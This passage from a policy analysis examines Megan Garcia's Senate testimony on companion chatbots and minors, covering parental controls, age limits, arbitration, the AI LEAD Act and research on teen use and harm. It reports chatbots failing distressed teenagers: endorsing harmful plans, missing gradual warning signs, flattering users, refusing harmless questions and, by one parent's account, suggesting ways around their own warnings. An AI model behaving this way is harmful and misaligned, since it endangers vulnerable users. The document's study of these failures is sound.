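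ITIF disputes the idea that attachment to a character is harmful in itself. It points out that children bond with Elmo from *Sesame Street* and adults with Taylor Swift, and that such one-sided relationships can help adolescents work out who they are. The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that a chatbot can answer a particular child at midnight and Elmo cannot. In Stewart, Saubestre and Gardner's *How should we approach chatbots’ mental health and privacy concerns?* (2026), a Brookings Institution podcast, Shae Gardner of the advocacy group LGBT Tech says that relationships on social media usually run from one person to many, while a chatbot feels one-to-one and more private.

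It is less clear how much a plainer design would help. Sydney Saubestre of the think tank New America says on the same podcast that people very quickly attribute human qualities to things they interact with, though she adds that companies deliberately encourage this. Prinstein, the psychologist who testified alongside the parents, asked for frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human. By Roose's account, Sewell knew that Dany was not a person, which suggests that reminders would not have been enough for him and gives more support to Garcia's demand for changes to the design itself.

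### Why Garcia distrusted parental controls

Garcia argued that parental controls "intervene too late." A parent can change settings only after the company has decided how the chatbot will talk, what it will remember and how it will respond to distress. She also accused the industry of using parental controls to avoid regulation of social media, and of now trying to do the same with chatbots.

Garcia complained that parental controls depend on information parents do not have. She had known to guard Sewell from social media but knew nothing about the dangers of chatbots. Controls can also fail when parents set them carefully. Her lawyers gave the example of a parent who uses Google's Family Link to block YouTube. Google's own app store then offers a game, apparently safe for four-year-olds, with a link to YouTube that bypasses the block.

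She had a newer example in ChatGPT's parental controls, which OpenAI introduced on September 29, 2025, about two weeks after the hearing. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent sends an invitation, which the teenager has to accept. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory, voice and image generation. The teenager's linked account also gets automatic limits on graphic content and on sexual, romantic or violent role-play.

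In her answers, Garcia cited a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, who got past the controls within minutes. A teenager could open another account without telling anyone. Memory was on by default, and so was the setting that lets the company train its models on a child's conversations. Raine cited the same column and called it "offensive" to shift responsibility to parents for a product whose design endangers its users.

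Defenders of parental controls say that families need different things. ITIF argues that parents should be able to adjust features because one that is harmful for one child may be valuable for another. The America First Policy Institute says some parents want strict limits, while others only want to know if their child is talking about self-harm. Without better tools, it says, parents must either block AI entirely or let their children use it without knowing what they encounter. Like Garcia, the institute believes companies' voluntary measures have failed, but it wants to give parents more power, while she wants a product that needs less supervision.

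Opinions of the controls varied even among Garcia's allies. Torney, who had testified beside her, called OpenAI's version "a good starting point" in the company's announcement. Cansu Canca, who directs Northeastern's Responsible AI Practice, was closer to Garcia's view. She said that parents now had to control the system themselves, and that the company should "fix the monster" by redesigning it instead of adding an alert to show where it is.

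Garcia's opposition to parental controls was less absolute than her language suggests. She conceded that they "may be better than absolutely nothing," and her own plan for alerts works only if a parent has linked accounts with a child. Her main concern was that lawmakers would accept controls instead of a safer product or legal consequences for an unsafe one.

### One message, three responses

Suppose a 15-year-old girl has talked to a companion chatbot every night for months. Then she types that she doesn't want to be alive any more.

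If the app has only a hotline message, a child can call the number but can also ignore it and keep typing, and the chatbot will keep replying. No adult learns what the child wrote. Raine said that ChatGPT often gave his son no crisis information, that its warnings did not stop the conversation when they did appear, and that it even suggested ways around them.

With parental controls like OpenAI's, if the girl has accepted her mother's invitation to link accounts, the company's software may detect the message and pass it to a small team of trained reviewers. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact her mother by email, text message and phone alert, unless her mother has opted out. If the girl never linked her account, or is using a second one, her mother gets no alert. The alert may also come late. In Fowler's test, according to Garcia's answers, a parent's email arrived about 24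 hours after the conversations that triggered it.

Under Garcia's proposals, the company would have tested the chatbot on messages like this before releasing it. The chatbot would tell the user that it is not human and that she needs to talk to someone who is, the answer Garcia told the Senate her son should have received. It would not continue discussing the subject that night or in later sessions, or save her words to personalise future replies. The company would flag the danger internally, tell her linked parent immediately and contact rescue personnel.

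If no parent had linked an account, the girl would depend on the rescuers. Garcia did not explain how a company would find her or how certain it should be before sending anyone. When OpenAI launched its parental controls, it was also still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

### False alarms and unsafe homes

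Garcia's plan does the most to involve another person in the girl's crisis, so it also does the most harm if the software is wrong, for example because she was quoting a song or writing a story. OpenAI admits that it will sometimes raise false alarms but thinks alerting a parent is better than staying silent. Altman took the same position on the day of the hearing, writing that the company puts safety "ahead of privacy and freedom for teens," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

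That is a good argument for messaging a parent, who can knock on a bedroom door, but a weaker one for sending an emergency crew. Human review would prevent some mistakes, but it takes time, and Garcia wanted parents to know immediately. Missed warnings are also a problem. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that testers who explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts on ChatGPT's later teen mode triggered no parental alerts.

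Alerts may also change what teenagers are willing to say. Canca questioned whether any teenager would choose a chatbot that might report a conversation to their parents. Alerts could make teenagers less safe by driving them to an app with no safeguards, or could lead them to talk to people instead of confiding in chatbots, which is what Garcia wanted. Nothing in her answers shows which is more likely.

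Some children are in danger from a parent. An alert could expose a girl to an abusive father, or reveal to a hostile family that their son is gay. Gardner, who speaks for LGBTQ young people, says discrimination can make a chatbot feel safer than a person. Garcia does not make an exception for such homes in her answers.

Companies could reduce this risk by telling a parent that a child may need help without passing on the conversation. OpenAI says it will share only the information needed to protect a teenager's safety. Companies could also alert someone outside the family. ITIF proposes that companion chatbots in roles like those of teachers, therapists or nurses have similar obligations to report abuse. But this rule would also require a company to judge from a chat whether the abuse is real.

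### Should under-18s have access at all?

At the hearing, Senator Katie Britt of Alabama asked each witness for the one change that would make a difference. Garcia said that chatbot technology "in its current form" was not safe for children, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. She asked for age verification so that under-18s would "not have access to chatbots." Torney asked for robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors.

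The other parents did not ask Britt for a ban. Doe said she was not against AI but wanted safeguards in place before release. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said that chatbots needed "some sense of morality built into them." When Klobuchar asked whether chatbots should interact with young users at all, he came closer to Garcia's position, wondering why the country needed companion AI for young people. At a minimum, he asked that chatbots never discuss suicide or self-harm with a minor.

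Garcia's written answers are less strict than what she told Britt. In them, she called for age assurance and verifiable parental consent for products that nobody has independently found safe for children. At the hearing, she had wanted to keep minors off chatbots because they were not safe. She also wrote that companies should not launch unproven products, so consent may be a fallback in case Congress refuses to go that far. Relying on consent fits poorly with her argument that parents lacked the knowledge to judge these products. Doe's answers contain the same passage, which suggests that the lawyers wrote it. Garcia's spoken answer is probably the better guide to what she wanted, since she later welcomed Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, announced in late October 2025.

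The parents' cases also raise the question of which chatbots an age limit should cover. ITIF wants lawmakers to separate companion chatbots from general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, which it says are not designed to simulate relationships. This would exempt homework tools and customer-service programs. But Adam Raine's family thought he was using a homework tool, and by his father's account it became his closest companion. An age limit based on a chatbot's intended purpose would not have covered the one he used.

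Critics of age limits object first to the age checks they require. EFF, a digital-rights group, opposes the GUARD Act partly because it would tie these checks to users' real identities. Adults would be checked too. EFF says millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank, and others would stop using a service rather than hand over such information. It accepts that some chatbots have had troubling interactions with minors, but prefers enforcement against the companies responsible and stronger privacy laws.

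In her answers, Garcia asks for "privacy preserving" methods but does not name one. ITIF suggests a setting that parents turn on once per device, which would signal to apps and websites that the user is a child. It needs no identity documents, but it works only if parents know to use it, and it would not stop a child from using a friend's phone, as some children Garcia had heard about did. OpenAI has tried estimating age from how people use their accounts, with a selfie check for anyone it wrongly treats as a minor. This is less intrusive than demanding ID from everyone, but it will sometimes misjudge a user's age.

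The think tank ITIF objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that a ban ignores differences in maturity between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, or between two 16-year-olds, and gives parents no way to consent. It says that young people use companions to practise social skills, get advice or have fun, and that most do not mistake them for friends. EFF gives the example of a family that wants a chatbot to help an isolated teenager practise talking to people. Garcia's consent rule would allow this, but the ban she described to Britt would not.

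Gardner's objection is harder to answer. She said that the deaths were failures, but that cutting vulnerable young people off from support they cannot find elsewhere would be another. At 15, she looked online to find out whether it was okay to be gay, because that felt safer than asking someone she knew. Today, she said, she would probably ask a chatbot. Saubestre noted that the Trump administration had cut $1 billion in school mental-health support in 2025, and she opposed banning children from what might be the only place they find some interaction.

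Prinstein, by contrast, told the senators that teenagers learn empathy and compromise through minor conflicts with other people, and that time spent with an agreeable chatbot takes those opportunities away. His argument applies best to teenagers who have people to talk to. Sewell had close family and, for a few weeks, a therapist, and Adam had parents and a brother he was close to. Gardner was talking about teenagers without that support, who might have no one to ask if they lost the chatbot.

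## What legal rights did they want for families?

Besides safety rules, Garcia and Doe wanted families to be able to sue a chatbot's maker in public. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Doe asked senators to preserve that right "in a court of law, not closed arbitrations." Their demands grew out of obstacles in the lawsuits they had already filed. Character.AI had tried to keep a judge from hearing Doe's case, and Garcia could not read messages that her lawyers had read.

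### Forced arbitration

Users accept a forced-arbitration clause along with an app's terms of service, before any dispute exists. In her statement to the Senate as A.F., Doe wrote that Character.AI relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Those terms capped liability at $100. If the cap held, a family could prove everything it alleged to a fair arbitrator and still recover less than an hour with a lawyer costs.

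By Doe's account, the company made clear that she would spend years in appeals if she refused to arbitrate. She agreed, hoping for a quick decision on whether the clause bound her son. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, her lawyers said that Character.AI then delayed paying the arbitrator's fees and made her son give a deposition (testimony under oath before trial) while he was in a mental-health institution, against his treatment team's advice. The company questioned him for no more than ten minutes. In autumn 2025, ten months after Doe filed her complaint, the arbitrator decided that the clause could not be enforced against her son, and the case went back to court.

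Doe had told senators that the company "refused to participate" in the arbitration. Her later answers describe delay, which fits the deposition better. She complained that companies get to choose the arbitrator, but the arbitrator in her son's case ruled for him. Her experience is therefore better evidence that the delay harmed her family than that arbitrators are biased.

Garcia argued that arbitration clauses should not bind children. In answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, she wrote that most states do not let a company enforce a contract against someone under 18. Depending on the state, a court treats the contract as if it had never existed or lets the young person cancel it at 18. A federal ban on forced arbitration would therefore mostly confirm existing law, but it would spare families the argument that took Doe ten months.

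Recent cases suggest that families cannot count on winning that argument. Law360's *Grindr Says Arbitration Order In Teen Death Suit Was Proper* describes how the estate of a 16-year-old girl was trying to undo an order sending its suit to arbitration. The girl was killed after a man allegedly used the dating app to lure her to his home. Federal appeals judges seemed more sympathetic to children in a gambling case involving the game platform Roblox. One asked whether the defendant wanted 9-year-olds to testify about whether they had entered a contract, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims*.

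An arbitration clause can also fail because users had no fair chance to see it. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a federal judge refused to send a billing suit against Elon Musk's xAI to arbitration because the sign-up page for its Grok chatbot did not make the terms conspicuous enough. A company can fix that problem with a clearer page, but a clearer page does not resolve an objection that the user was a child.

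Businesses usually defend arbitration as faster and cheaper than going to court. Doe's lawyers conceded that it might be, although for her it had been slower and more expensive. Arbitration is also private, which could matter to a parent like Garcia, who had hesitated to sue publicly. But privacy also keeps other parents from learning what a product did, and Doe's lawyers objected that families cannot appeal a bad decision. Under a ban on forced arbitration, a family and a company could still choose to arbitrate once a dispute had begun, so families who wanted speed or privacy would lose little.

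### Access to a dead child's chats

Character Technologies' trade-secret claim covered statements Sewell made in the minutes before his death. Garcia's lawyers had read the statements and referred to them in a September 8, 2025 filing that opposed the founders' attempt to have the claims against them dismissed. Garcia told the Senate that keeping the statements from her was "unconscionable."

Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant evidence, but a company can usually ask for limits on who sees the sensitive parts, so lawyers can often read documents that their clients cannot. The company's position on whether the messages were trade secrets is known mainly through Garcia, who cited her own lawyers' filing and did not mention any ruling by the judge on the question.

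A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Character Technologies could argue that its model's replies reveal how the model works, or that a large store of conversations is valuable for training. Neither argument is convincing for a boy's last messages, because he wrote them himself and a few minutes of one user's chat would tell a competitor very little.

Senator Booker asked the parents about companies whose terms of service describe chat logs as "proprietary data" that cannot be disclosed in litigation. Garcia answered that companies apply this label to personal information, while users have no real chance to assert their own privacy rights. Her lawyers did obtain the messages in her case, which suggests that the label does not always prevent disclosure.

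Garcia asked Congress to stop companies from using trade secrecy to withhold children's data from their parents. Her request also covers living children, and in an unsafe home, giving parents a full transcript would put a child in more danger than sending them an alert. After a child's death that danger is gone, but the chats may still contain friends' secrets or things the child never wanted a parent to read.

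Garcia sued as the personal representative of Sewell's estate, a role most parents do not have, which authorised her to act for him after his death. Congress could give such representatives a right to the chats without letting parents read every living teenager's conversations. Garcia did not draw that distinction, but it would have addressed her own complaint with less intrusion on other children's privacy.

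Control of the chats became a public issue again after Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that a group of state attorneys general told the court it should address privacy and the protection of minors before the company could sell its data. A law could address both their concern that a stranger might buy the conversations and Garcia's concern that a mother could not read them.

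### The AI LEAD Act

Garcia and Doe wanted the law to treat chatbots as products so that families would not always have to prove carelessness. Judge Conway had agreed to treat Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in its design, but other courts were free to disagree.

Senator Durbin, a former trial lawyer, told the parents at the hearing that he was working on a bill to settle the matter. He and Hawley introduced it thirteen days later, on September 29, 2025. The *AI LEAD Act* would treat every AI system as a product and let people harmed by one sue its developer in federal court. They could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care. Harm would include mental anguish, which matters to families like Doe's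 whose children survived.

The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A company could not avoid liability just by showing that nobody had programmed a chatbot to write a particular message.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl harms herself after months of sexual role-play with a companion chatbot. Her parents would normally have to prove careless design by showing that a reasonable alternative, such as a version without romance for minors, would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If they sued over missing warnings, the court would presume that the danger was not obvious to someone her age. They would still have to prove that the company's failure was a proximate cause of her injuries, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. The company could argue that she was already depressed or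 that the alternative would not have helped.

The bill also addresses the obstacles Doe met. It would void terms that waive a user's rights, rule out "any forum or procedure", or unreasonably limit liability. It does not mention arbitration, but an arbitration clause that keeps a family out of court rules out a forum, and a $100 cap on a claim for serious injury would be hard to call reasonable. Families would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and for a child's own claim that period would not start until the child turned 18. States could keep stronger protections, which was Garcia's first request to Congress.

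In other respects the bill offers less than Garcia wanted. She hoped to hold investors accountable as well as companies, but the bill covers only developers and "deployers", the people or firms that use or operate an AI system. It has no rule on aiding and abetting, one of her theories against Google, so a similar claim might still have to rely on state law. It also does not mention Section 230, so companies can still argue that the statute shields them.

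Courts would apply the new rules to any suit filed after the bill became law, even if the harm came earlier. This would help families who had not yet sued, but *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, on the law-news site Mondaq, warns of "due process and fairness concerns." A company might have to pay for conduct that was lawful, or not clearly unlawful, at the time. The concern is weaker where state law already forbade the conduct, as Garcia and Doe alleged in their suits.

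The bill had five sponsors from both parties but has made little progress. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, its last action was referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026, and there was no sign of a vote by early December. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

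Party politics may be part of the reason. Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Still, in October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

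### Free speech and innovation

The free-speech objection is that a lawsuit can suppress ideas as effectively as a censor. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued in Garcia's case that if the First Amendment does not protect AI output, the government will have "almost limitless power" over the information these systems can provide. Private plaintiffs could also use the threat of unpredictable lawsuits to make developers remove views the plaintiffs dislike. For example, a company that fears a jury verdict might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide in a novel or answering a teenager's questions about sex. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also supported an immediate appeal.

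Garcia compared the chatbot to an adult who sends a child sexual messages, and she asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI. Congress cannot settle that alone, because the courts decide what the Constitution protects. The AI LEAD Act's findings state that the Act sets rules for liability "without implicating expressive speech", but a judge could disagree.

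Prinstein, the psychologist at the hearing, had a better answer. He said the problem was the programming that keeps children engaged and makes them think they are talking to a human, "not the content." A court could order age checks or a way to alert parents without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express. His distinction is less useful when a family blames a death on particular replies, as Garcia partly did. Blumenthal's argument that a service offered for profit has no First Amendment privilege is too broad, since the First Amendment protects newspapers and films that are sold for profit.

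*Understanding S2937*, from the civic-action site Modern Action, lists the objections that small developers might struggle to comply with the AI LEAD Act and that strict liability might drive AI development to countries with looser rules. The first objection is serious because the bill is so broad. It has no exemption for small firms, and its definition of AI could include ordinary software that makes recommendations. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, which has little to do with the harms the parents described. A bill limited to companion chatbots and physical or psychological harm would have given Garcia most of what she wanted at less risk to other developers.

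The second objection is weaker. A company that moved abroad but still served Americans would remain subject to the law, because foreign developers would have to name a US agent to receive legal papers.

In response to such worries, Doe said carmakers had added seat belts "without stopping innovation." MLex's *US Senators Hawley, Durbin introduce bill to classify AI systems as products* (2025) quotes a similar comparison with a defective toy car, where parents can sue the manufacturer. The toy is the better example for a liability bill, because the requirement for seat belts in new cars came from a federal safety rule. Neither comparison shows how much liability would cost a small software firm.

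### What a lawsuit can and cannot do

A safety rule can protect children before anyone is hurt, and it applies to every company at once. Families usually sue after the harm, but they can win compensation and force a company to hand over internal documents. They can also sue without waiting for an official to act, whereas *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) explains that only state attorneys general could enforce the GUARD Act.

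Families can also sue over failures that lawmakers did not anticipate. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a session. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Nhando points out that neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act would require a company to act on such a flag. A jury could still decide that doing nothing was unreasonable. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that broke a safety rule would be legally defective with respect to the risk the rule addressed. Obeying the rule would help the company's defence but not guarantee that it won.

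The benefits are limited for a family already harmed. Damages could pay for the residential care Doe's son needed, but they could not make up for the years he lost, and he had to give a deposition for the lawsuit while he was ill. Garcia settled, on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what had caused Sewell's death.

A family can also win a lawsuit against a company that cannot pay. Anyone with a new claim against Character Technologies would now usually have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. The AI LEAD Act would let families pursue claims against a deployer when the developer is insolvent, but Character Technologies was both the developer and the deployer of its app.

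## How strong is the evidence behind their warnings?

Garcia and her allies warn that many children use chatbots, that chatbots respond badly when a child is in danger, that children come to depend on them, and that some children harm themselves or die by suicide as a result. Surveys firmly support the claim about use, and tests support the claim about bad responses, especially from companion chatbots. There is much less research on dependence, and no study has yet followed young people over time to see whether talking to chatbots changes their risk of suicide.

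### How many minors use chatbots

At the September 2025 hearing, Torney told the senators that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. His organisation, Common Sense Media, had published the figure two months earlier in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the survey. The institute questioned 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 between April 30 and May 14, 2025, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). Of these, 719 came from a randomly recruited panel and 341 from a panel that was not randomly recruited.

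The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out that this could include general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, found the result so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ChatGPT. He told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that he still thought it likely that a lot of them used companions.

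The Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions, asked 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about chatbots in general between September 25 and October 9, 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots and about three in ten teenagers use them daily. The survey's margin of error is 3.3 percentage points.

Companion chatbots are only one kind of chatbot, so the share of teenagers who have used one should be smaller than the share who have used any chatbot. The surveys show the reverse, by eight points, which is more than Pew's margin of error can explain. The wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap. A teenager who had once tried something that seemed like a digital friend could say yes to Common Sense Media's question, while one who had only used a chatbot for help with algebra could say yes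 to Pew's. Neither figure shows how many teenagers have a long relationship with a character, as Sewell did.

Pew's breakdown of chatbot use by purpose is more relevant to these warnings. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of teenagers had used chatbots to find information and 54 percent for schoolwork, but only 16 percent for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

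Other surveys put emotional use higher. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent in a similar survey a year earlier. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which is a little under a third of all the children surveyed. These numbers may not conflict, because more people will say they have discussed a feeling than sought support.

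Common Sense Media has sometimes blurred the distinction between using AI for companionship and using it for mental-health support. In November 2025 it wrote that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship and that mental-health support is therefore one of the most common uses. But in its own survey on AI companions, just over one in ten of the teenagers who had used a companion had done so for mental-health advice or emotional support.

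The surveys better support Garcia's complaint that parents do not know. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 63.3 percent of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice said they had told no one, and only 16.4 percent had told a trusted adult. Most children still prefer to take personal problems to people. In the March 2026 survey, 5 percent said they would turn to a chatbot first, but 16 percent of the least happy children said so.

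### How chatbots respond to a child in danger

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of chatbots in an adolescent crisis. The researchers chose 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. With each chatbot, one researcher posed as an adolescent in three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

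They judged 25 of the 30 conversations with general assistants appropriate, but only 10 of the 45 with companions. The assistants referred the adolescent to a specific source of help in 22 conversations, and the companions in 5. Each chatbot faced each emergency only once, and the scripts came from medical teaching cases, not from real teenagers' chats. Even so, the difference is far too large to be a likely result of chance, and it supports Garcia's concern about the kind of product her son used.

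In a smaller pilot study, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), fictional troubled teenagers put six harmful proposals to ten therapy and companion bots. The bots endorsed the proposals almost a third of the time, and the two companion bots endorsed more than half. All ten responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity" because they failed to detect what she meant.

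Common Sense Media tests chatbots through accounts that present the tester as a teenager. In written testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Torney described a test of Meta AI that used accounts for 14-year-olds and was released in August 2025. Even when testers clearly mentioned self-harm or suicide, Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one conversation in five. Torney said the Washington Post had independently corroborated many of the results.

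That autumn the organisation published a broader test with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab after four months of work (Klein, 2025, *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*). According to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the testers used GPT-5 in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash through teenage accounts with parental controls or supervision switched on, and Meta AI through teenage accounts. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no protections for teenagers because its maker, Anthropic, requires users to be adults. The scenarios covered 13 mental-health conditions, some in a single message and others over a long conversation.

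All four chatbots had improved at handling direct statements about suicide. They generally expressed concern, gave a crisis line and encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult. They did much worse when the signs emerged gradually. One tester described symptoms of psychosis and then said she had built a tool that showed her the future, and Gemini congratulated her. Meta AI raised the possibility of an eating disorder but dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered signs, though the psychiatrists still advised teenagers not to use any of the four for emotional support.

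Such examples prove that serious failures happen, but not how often. Common Sense Media also has a stake in the result, since it was already petitioning Meta to remove AI companions for under-18s. Brewster's team guarded against bias better by hiding the chatbots' names from the raters. Outsiders have trouble doing more, because companies do not publish how often their safety filters miss dangerous messages. Torney told senators in writing that his organisation's tests technically break the terms of service of almost every major platform. OpenAI's rules, for example, forbid "unsolicited safety testing."

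OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, report that the latest models get nearly perfect scores on existing safety benchmarks. They see this partly as a sign that the benchmarks are no longer useful, because most tests send a single message written by a researcher. Teenagers are more likely to hint, joke and return to a subject days later, and chatbots have tended to fail under those conditions.

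The review also describes the opposite failure, in which a chatbot refuses a harmless question such as "What is suicide?" Some test results are better. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, two chatbots typically expressed sympathy for a fictional adolescent who kept asking how to lose weight quickly, but explained why doing so was a bad idea.

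A recent test suggests that the human help behind a chatbot may matter as much as the chatbot's replies. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, which were often no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini. But when testers simulated a crisis on two apps designed for schools, a trained human phoned the account's guardian within 15 minutes. Garcia had asked for something similar. The new institute that ran the test is partly funded by makers of technology it evaluates, though it says it keeps full control of its findings.

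None of these studies involved real children in distress. Surveys draw on real children's answers, but the results vary widely. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.7 percent of 3,466 American adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, only 17 percent of chatbot users said a chatbot had ever shown or told them anything that was not OK or not meant for their age. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because nearly all of the incidents in the second survey would have to involve encouragement to self-harm. The surveys used different questions and age groups, and nobody checked the answers against chat logs.

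### Do minors become dependent?

Researchers usually distinguish dependence from heavy use. A dependent user loses control, feels distress without the product and keeps using it despite the damage. Nagata and colleagues cite interview studies in which adolescents and young adults describe all three, including lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and relapses after trying to stop. The interviews show that some young people have the experience Garcia attributes to her son, but they don't show how many do.

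In the March 2026 survey, one in five children who used AI said it would be hard to go without it for a month, as did 42 percent of daily users. Only 4 percent of users said it would be very hard. The question covered every kind of AI, including homework help and search summaries, so the answers are weak evidence of attachment to a character. A more relevant finding is that a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

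In the same survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its survey cannot show whether AI makes children lonely, lonely children turn to AI, or something else causes both.

Researchers have to question the same people more than once to separate these explanations. Nagata and colleagues report that in one such study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Distressed teenagers turned to AI for escape and company. The finding is the best evidence against the claim that chatbots make healthy children ill, and it fits other studies in which people who use AI for learning have no worse mental health than others, and sometimes better.

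This is still a single study, and it measured dependence on AI in general, so its results may not apply to a companion built to express love. It could also have found no overall effect even if a small number of dependent teenagers deteriorated badly while most stayed the same and some improved. The finding would not clear a company whose product attracts children who are already unwell, because those children most need a good response.

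### Do chatbots cause suicide or self-harm?

Whether a chatbot caused a death depends on what would have happened without it. Sewell's chat logs show what a character wrote to him shortly before he died, but not whether he would have lived if the reply had been different or if he had never opened the app. His anxiety and trouble at school do not rule out the chatbot as a cause, because several causes can contribute to one death, but they make its contribution very difficult to isolate.

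Logs can still settle narrower questions, such as whether a child told the chatbot about a danger, whether it offered help and whether it discouraged the child from telling a parent. They are stronger evidence of cause when a specific idea appears in the chatbot's messages before it appears in the child's behaviour. Doe said her son's self-harm followed this pattern. A court could have compared her dates with the logs, his medical records and the testimony of people who knew him.

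No jury weighed that kind of evidence in Garcia's case, but some researchers have begun to treat her allegations as findings. Zuromski and colleagues write that recent cases "have demonstrated" serious harm. They cite a 14-year-old, evidently Sewell, and say his chatbot never encouraged him to speak to his family or to professionals. But according to press reports of his chats, at least one character did.

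Collecting more cases strengthens the evidence only a little. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a 2026 review of 36 cases from the media, in which adolescents were more likely than adults to have suffered the most severe outcomes. But journalists report deaths and breakdowns, not conversations in which a chatbot made no difference or persuaded someone to call a friend. Suicidal thoughts are also common among teenagers. In a 2023 government survey cited by McBain and colleagues, 20.4 percent of high-school students had considered attempting suicide. Even if chatbots had no effect, about 64 in every 100 of these students would be chatbot users, assuming they were as likely to use them as other teenagers.

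Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal children to a chatbot known to respond badly. To learn whether chatbots raise suicide risk, they would have to follow a large group of young people and compare those who confide in chatbots with similar people who do not. Zuromski and colleagues found no such study of suicide risk, help-seeking or treatment. Such studies are difficult because suicide is rare, though suicidal thoughts are not, and because companies hold the conversations. Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far does not point to chatbots as a direct cause of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, though they think chatbots may worsen existing problems.

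Claims of benefit have the same gap. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7 percent of those who had asked for mental-health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. That may reflect good advice or, as the researchers warn, chatbots' tendency to flatter. *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* argues that a chatbot can be a first point of contact for a young person with no other support, and should then offer a short, tested exercise outside the chat instead of improvising therapy. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has shown that today's chatbots prevent suicides either.

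### The psychologists' case for acting early

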